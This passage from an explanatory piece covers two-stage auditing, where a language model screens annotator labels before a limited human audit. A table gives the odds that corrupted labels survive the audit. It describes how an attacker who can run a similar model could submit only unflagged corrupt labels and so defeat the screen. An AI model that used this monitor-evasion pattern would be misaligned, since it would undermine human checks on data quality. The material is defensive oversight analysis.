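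In simulations with 50 targets, a first-stage budget one-fiftieth the size of the audit budget clearly improved the defender's result when the quick checks were accurate and used few resources. In another test, the first stage saved more resources than it used at every level of accuracy tried. These were random games, and Liu and Shen assumed that the attacker could not influence the clues.

That assumption matters for label audits. Suppose a language model screens all 1,000 labels and flags 5% of the honest ones. The defender can audit 100 labels, so it rechecks every flagged label and chooses the rest at random from the unflagged ones.

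| Share of corrupted labels the screen flags | Audit rate for a corrupted label | Chance that all 30 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 0.03% |
| 5% (no better than guessing) | 10% | 4% |
| 0% | 5.4% | 19% |

Even a weak screen makes the attack very unlikely to succeed if the attacker can't adapt to it. But an annotator who can run a similar model could submit corrupted labels only when that model doesn't flag them. The screen would then help the attacker by using up about half the audits on honest work. A defender who uses a screen should audit enough unflagged labels at random, and use those audits to check whether the screen still catches corruption.
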